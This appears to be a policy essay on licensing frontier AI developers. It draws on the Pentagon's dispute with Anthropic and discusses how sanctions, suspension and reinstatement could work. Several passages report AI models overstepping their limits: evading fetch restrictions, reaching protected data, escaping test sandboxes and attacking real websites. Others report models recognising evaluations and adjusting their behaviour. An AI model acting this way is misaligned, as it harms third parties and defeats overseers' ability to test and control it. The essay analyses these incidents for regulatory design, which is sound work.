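The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government offered no contrary evidence and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

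The Pentagon's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which the memo based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive, and it failed to do so. Michael had even emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

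Lin also found a violation of due process, because the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond first and had shown no urgent need to act. She relied partly on an August ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court had held that the Pentagon must first notify a company and show it the unclassified evidence, unless there is a specific need for haste.

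The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly refused a contract term. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other suppliers.

#### The appeals court's ruling

The same Washington court heard the challenge under the second law. In April it refused to block that designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, records that the court weighed military needs during an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

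The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) interprets a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product and so prevent it from working as needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that this was enough for the law to apply, whatever Anthropic's motives. It accepted that the Pentagon could keep using an old version, but pointed out that it would need new ones, which Anthropic would train.

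The majority found no retaliation. According to the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing military work, and that the Pentagon had acted only when the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows delayed notice for urgent national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered any mistake about urgency harmless. Anthropic had submitted its objections afterwards, and Hegseth had rejected them in June.

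Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that "manipulate" refers to deceptive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

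#### Which court was right

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. But the two courts also reached opposite conclusions about speech and due process on largely the same facts.

On speech, the majority's timeline makes it likely that Anthropic would have avoided the designation by accepting the contract term. But it does not show that a company that refused quietly would have received the same punishment. Such a company might only have lost the contract. Anthropic's public statements probably made a difference, since the Pentagon complained about the press in its own memo.

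The majority's view of harmless error is less convincing. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, so his refusal to reverse it in June is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard from Anthropic first. If courts routinely excuse a missing hearing because a later appeal failed, agencies will have little reason to hold hearings on time.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, which he also supported in a brief to the appeals court. He argues that the military cannot rely on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it justifies a formal exclusion only if ordinary purchasing rules could not keep Claude out of contractors' work. Michael did not mention that problem in his memo.

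On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still undecided on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is void and the other is in force.

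A developer that lost a license would probably have a stronger speech claim than Anthropic had. Courts give the government more freedom when it chooses suppliers than when it regulates what companies may sell to everyone else. But a judge who deferred to the Pentagon on national security might defer to the Commerce Department too.

### A power to punish and to censor

Critics from opposite political camps fear that any power to stop a model will become a way to punish companies the government dislikes. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes approval before release. He expects any agency with that power to become political, and sees a particular risk of retaliation because AI produces speech. The Center for American Progress wants stronger rules for frontier AI and accepts that a president may need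 to restrict a model temporarily, but it objects to letting any president do so alone and in secret.

A government could use such a power to punish a company for what its managers say, as Lin found the Pentagon had done, or to control what its model says. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". It also imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one company's model while clearing another from a company in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but nobody outside the government could easily find out if it had.

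The First Amendment provides some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused a New York official of using her power over insurance companies to make them cut ties with it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead and held that officials may not suppress speech indirectly by threatening third parties. But this protection only helps if someone knows about the pressure, can prove it and is willing to sue. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it had no order to appeal and good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

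The best reply to those who oppose any statute is that a government that can already stop a model with a phone call and an old export law gains little extra power from a statute requiring it to explain its decisions. Londoño himself argues that informal control is worse than formal licensing because outsiders can neither trace nor dispute the decisions. He wants Congress to set limits, with published reasons and a chance to appeal.

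A statute is not enough to protect developers, though. The 2018 procurement law required a written finding, consideration of less intrusive measures, notice, and court review, yet the Pentagon excluded Anthropic without hearing from it first. A vague definition and an exception for urgency weakened those protections. Officials can also choose whichever law has the fewest conditions. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply whatever legal power the government uses. Without such a rule, a carefully written licensing law would protect developers only when officials chose to use it.

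### Safeguards and speed

Smith argued in 2024 that speed may be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. Most protections against retaliation would add little delay, because they can take effect after the first order.

Officials would need a few hours to write reasons for publication. These are most useful if officials write them before they act, because a judge can then compare them with later explanations. On March 17, Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, he left that claim out of his next statement. Officials should not publish instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, but they could give those details to the developer and a judge.

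**A burden of proof on the government** need not delay an order if the standard starts low and rises. Credible evidence could be enough for the first two weeks, after which officials would have to prove their case. The law should specify that they must prove the underlying facts, such as that the model can help build a weapon and that its safeguards fail. If they had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, they could never act against a 2% chance of a very large one.

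An expiry date forces officials to reconsider an exclusion without delaying its start. Anthropic's exclusion had no end date, and the appeals court ruled 206 days after Hegseth signed it. If the exclusion had expired every 45 days unless renewed, the Pentagon would have had to justify renewing it four times by then. But renewal could become a formality unless someone independent checks the new evidence.

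**Court approval before an order** is the only one of the four that could seriously slow the government down. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, and the appeals court took four weeks to decide Anthropic's emergency request. A judge who heard only from the government, as with search warrants, could rule much faster, but in this case nobody would have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude worked. Both points support the compromise suggested for Anthropic's draft bill, in which officials act first in an emergency and a court reviews the order within two weeks, as long as the judge hears both sides.

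Except in an emergency, a judge should hear the case before the government withdraws a permission. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it could surely have waited two weeks for a hearing.

Two other safeguards would have helped in this dispute. The Pentagon's own rules called for its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the assessment instead. An AI law should bar officials who negotiate with a developer from also assessing its risk. It should also require officials to explain why they are restricting one model but not comparable ones. Writing that explanation would take perhaps a day, but the Pentagon would have found it difficult to justify restricting only Claude after conceding that Claude was no riskier than its competitors.

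## What a license for a frontier developer would have to specify

A judge can hold officials to the terms of a license only if somebody has written them. Nobody has written them for frontier developers. Some terms that are simple for a family doctor are hard to specify for a company that trains AI, including who or what should hold the license.

### Company, model, activity or executive

A medical license covers the person who does the work. At a frontier developer, one team trains a model, another tests it, and an executive decides when to release it.

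The coverage of most AI laws and bills depends at least partly on features of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should cover companies instead, partly because definitions of a powerful model go out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved partly by spending longer on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

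A law that regulates models also has to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a strict definition would require paperwork for every small change, and a loose one would miss important changes. A law that regulates companies avoids this problem because it can require a developer to report regularly on everything it is training, storing or running.

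Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might pass safety tests, but the two could be dangerous together.

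Some writers compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. What a manufacturer does after selling a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison to banks is convincing for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer keeps changing the model's safeguards, but open weights are more like the pill.

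Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. That includes a company spending $2 billion a year, which the FRONTIER Act would not require to hire an inspector. A developer could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control. A more serious weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They take no position on whether developers should need licenses at all.

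The case for licensing individual models is that a regulator can withdraw one without restricting the rest of the company, as the US government did with Anthropic in June.

Licensing activities separately, as ControlAI proposes, also allows partial sanctions. The licenses would have to cover internal use as well as training and release. In July 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release tests. A license that covered only releases would not have applied to those tests.

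The argument for licensing executives is that it would deter managers from cutting corners, since they bear little of the company's loss when they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. If that officer and the chief executive both had to sign the company's safety reports, and could lose the right to hold such a job for signing a false one, each would personally have something to lose, as Hayes does. Licensing only the risk officer would make that officer a convenient scapegoat, since the chief executive usually decides when to release a model.

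A law could combine controls on the company, its activities, its models and its executives. The company should hold the license, because it controls the models, the staff and the records. The license should treat training, internal use and release as separate permissions, and the regulator should be able to issue an order against a single model. Two executives should be accountable for the reports. This arrangement would be far too complicated for licensing thousands of doctors, but Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

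### What a regulator can take away

A regulator can withdraw a permission only if it can stop the activity and check that it has stopped.

It is easiest to check that a model has been withdrawn when it is hosted, meaning that customers use it through the developer's servers or a cloud company's. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, anyone with an account could see that it was gone. Anthropic also offered the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a withdrawal order would have to cover those companies, and inspectors would have to check each service. A dishonest developer might bring the model back under another name. Inspectors could ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers, although they might miss a copy that the developer had retrained.

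Internal use is much harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how much an outsider can learn in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a high level of access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

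Inspectors can get inside a developer that agrees to admit them, and a license could make that access compulsory. To check that staff had stopped using a suspended model, inspectors could examine records of who ran it and on which machines. But the company keeps those records, just as Eric Gordon wrote the patient notes that his monitor read, so the regulator would also need employees who could safely report a breach. A breach could be serious because the developer could use the suspended model to build its successor. METR's study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

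Cutting off computing power could stop training even at a company that defied the regulator. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it. If the regulator suspended the training license, it could order Microsoft to stop the work and check Microsoft's records instead of relying on OpenAI's. This would work less well for a developer that owned its data centers or rented some abroad. It can also be difficult to tell what the chips are doing. A regulator that wanted a company to stop training but keep serving hospitals would need more than electricity bills to distinguish the two.

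None of these methods can recall open weights once they are published. The regulator therefore has to decide whether to allow the release beforehand, and it should demand stronger evidence of safety than it would for a hosted model.

For example, suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and the regulator stops it after one month, the expected harm is $50 million. If the developer has published the weights, the release can't be undone, so the harm continues and the expected total after a year is $600 million.

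*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, recommends that decisions to block or release a model be time-bound and as reversible as possible. A decision to allow open weights can't be reversed once the weights are published. The license should therefore require separate permission to publish weights, but not ban it, since open weights let outsiders study and adapt models. Theft has the same effect as publication, so the license should also set security standards for the weights.

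### What should count against a developer

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misbehaved on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

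Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged that the real-world impact was minimal. A strict regulator could still treat the report as a list of violations. But if Anthropic lost its license over incidents it had found and disclosed itself, every developer would have a reason to stop looking for its own.

Much of this investigation can be done only by the developer. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to investigate its more serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic found that models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, and that one had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

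Anthropic had a good defense of the models' behavior, because the test instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. It then did an experiment that weakened this defense. It edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic published the transcript and concluded that the behavior was misaligned but narrow and unlikely to occur in ordinary use. A company that expected a regulator to use the result against it might never have done the experiment.

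Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to developers whose models had dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to investigate or disclose those properties. Sanctions create the same incentive.

Some incidents become public without the developer reporting them. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that its model was responsible, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI may have needed those days to trace the attack, but a developer should still get less credit for confirming what a victim has already found than for reporting something nobody else knew.

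The developer has much the same choice as Hayes did over her error. If the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident, a $500 million suspension would cost the developer $100 million on average if it stayed silent and the full $500 million if it reported. If the law instead required only a $50 million repair after a prompt report but imposed a $1 billion penalty for hiding an incident, silence would cost $200 million on average, four times as much as reporting. Reporting would be cheaper as long as the chance of discovery was above 5%.

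Penalizing developers only for hiding incidents rewards them for not looking, because a developer can't hide an incident it never found. The license should therefore specify which records a developer must keep, for how long, and how thoroughly it must search them. A regulator could test the search by planting a few staged incidents and counting how many the developer reports.

A developer should risk its license if it fails to search for problems, reports late, alters records, breaks an order or leaves a known fault unrepaired, but it should not lose the license over an incident that it found, reported and fixed. If a reported danger is continuing, the regulator must still be able to stop the model, no matter who reported it. Even a short emergency suspension costs money, so promising leniency cannot completely remove a developer's temptation to stay silent.

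The license also has to distinguish small faults from large ones. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades. Minor ones get past a filter's safety margin without reaching clearly harmful behavior, narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behavior, and universal ones unlock a wide range. A license could require the developer to record minor jailbreaks, report narrow ones promptly and accept immediate restrictions after a universal one. But Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, so someone other than the developer should do the grading. The scale also doesn't cover a model that misbehaves when nobody is trying to trick it, as Claude did on the government websites.

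### How long a suspension should last

An AI developer that returns after a year may find that its rivals have far better models, whereas a doctor who is away that long returns to much the same profession.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would need for the task. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If rivals keep improving at that rate, their time horizon after *t* months grows by a factor of

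*2^(t / 3.6)*

The table applies this to several lengths of suspension, for a rival whose model starts with a time horizon of 10 hours.

| Suspension | Growth in the rival's time horizon | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as for Fable 5 | 12% | 11.2 hours |
| 45 days, the limit on a provisional order in the FRONTIER Act | 33% | 13.3 hours |
| 90 days, the limit on a final order before renewal | 77% | 17.7 hours |
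| One year | About tenfold | About 100 hours |

By this measure, a developer can recover fairly easily from a suspension of a few weeks, but a year-long suspension could leave it unable to compete. The figures are only a rough guide.

The rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it under different assumptions, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. With a 10% change in either direction, a year's suspension would set a developer back by a factor of between eight and thirteen. The time horizons are much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

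The meaning of a tenfold increase is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models are also weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

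Progress in real work may be slower too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of tasks AI can do, based on METR's measure, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks AI could do at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant gap would not affect the calculation above, because rivals would still improve at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so a tenfold gain on METR's tasks probably means a smaller gain in practice.

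The calculation also measures rivals' gains, which differ from the suspended developer's losses. A developer that can't release a model can still train the next one, so it loses sales and customers but may keep up technically. It falls behind at the full rate only if the regulator also stops its development. A law should therefore set a shorter time limit for training suspensions than for release suspensions, unless the training itself is dangerous.

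The strongest argument against long suspensions is that foreign rivals could overtake the suspended developer. Suppose a regulator stops all development at an American company that is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival. The company would still be more than five months ahead after 18 days, but six months behind after a year. This calculation doesn't depend on METR's measure, but it assumes the rival keeps up its pace without copying the leader.

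The United States would lose less than the company, because other American developers would keep working. The argument is much stronger against stopping all of them at once. A regulator could also apply the same rules to foreign models sold in the United States, although it couldn't stop their use elsewhere or recall downloaded weights.

A reasonable rule would end each suspension after 30 days unless the regulator renewed it based on current evidence. The developer should then go on probation and regain an unrestricted license only when it meets the conditions for reinstatement. PG&E's probation, by contrast, ended on a fixed date even though the company was still starting fires.

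### What earns reinstatement

The developer should first show that it has fixed the cause. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also searched recent tests for similar problems and found several configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Inspectors could check such a repair by recreating the incident and seeing whether the filter stopped it, though they could not be sure that it would stop a different kind of escape.

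A second condition is independent testing, which few organizations could do. ARI wants the government to run the tests at first because no independent private market for them exists yet. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically and proposes at least $100 million a year. AI might eventually help to design the tests, and Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now close to METR's standard for designing evaluations. The regulator would still need skilled people.

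A regulator would also need to know whether the tests predict how a model behaves in real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations.

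This could keep a safe model off the market, but the opposite error is also possible, because a model that correctly guesses the purpose of a test might look safer than it is. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the test was for changed them substantially, and giving it the wrong purpose moved them in the opposite direction.

Models seem to act on guesses that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to recognize a test and let that affect a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Another AI model scored the transcripts, and Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse. Until developers can measure that effect,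 passing a test should not be enough for reinstatement.

A third condition is changed management. The regulator can easily check whether the people responsible have left, but it can't judge their successors' character any more reliably than a court can judge a disbarred lawyer's. Promises are also weak evidence, since ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. A better condition would change who makes the decisions, for example by requiring that the person who can block a release not report to the person whose bonus depends on it.

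The fourth condition is a monitored return before full reinstatement. The regulator could first let a limited group of customers use the model, as the government did with Mythos 5, and compare its behavior in use with its test results. This would provide evidence that testing alone can't.

### One incident, from warning to revocation and back

The table shows how every sanction would apply to Tarn, an invented developer. Tarn's license has separate permissions for training, internal use and release, and the company must search its records and report incidents within three days.

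| Month | What happens at Tarn | What the regulator does | Is there a reliable test today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent in a test breaks into a hospital supplier's server. Tarn finds the incident and reports it in two days | Issues a warning and orders a repair | Yes, for the break-in and the report. **No**, for whether Tarn missed others |
| 1 | Tarn adds a filter | Recreates the incident and accepts the repair | Yes, for the same attack. **No**, for new ones |
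| 4 | An agent escapes through a tool that the filter does not cover | Imposes probation, with inspectors on site and human approval for any test that uses the internet | Yes, for the approvals. **No**, for whether Tarn is safer overall |
| 7 | Managers turn off the filter to finish a model on time | Suspends the model's release and internal use for 30 days | Yes, for the filter. **No**, for how dangerous the model is |
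| 8 | Staff secretly use the model to build the next one, then delete the records | Revokes permission to train or release new models, and leaves older ones on sale | Yes, for the deletion, if inspectors have copies. **No**, for secret use without a tip or outside records |
| 20 | New managers apply to return with a repaired model | Tests the model and reviews who can block a release | Yes, for who has left. **No**, for how the model or the managers will behave |
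| 21 | Tarn offers the model to approved customers | Monitors it for six months | Partly, because rare failures may not appear |
| 27 | Tarn applies for full reinstatement | Restores the license | Partly, for the same reason |

The regulator can usually prove what Tarn did, but it cannot reliably predict what Tarn or its model will do next. The license should therefore let it impose most sanctions once it has proved a breach. In month 7, the regulator could suspend Tarn for turning off the filter and would not first have to establish how likely a disaster was. An emergency suspension would still require a judgment about danger, which is a good reason to keep it short.

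Tarn's revocation lasts a year, much less than the five years a disbarred lawyer usually waits. But if time horizons kept growing at the rate METR measured, those of Tarn's rivals would grow tenfold in that year, and many of Tarn's researchers would probably leave. Revocation could therefore be permanent in practice even if the developer were allowed to reapply. A regulator should reserve revocation for deception and defiance, such as the secret use and deleted records in month 8.

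The license should also state in advance the pass mark for the monitored return. Suppose approved customers give the model 10,000 tasks and the monitors find no break-ins. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If Tarn's model handled a million tasks a day after full reinstatement, there could be up to 300 break-ins a day. To show that the rate was below one in a million, Tarn would need about 3 million tasks without a break-in, and the monitors would have to catch any that occurred.
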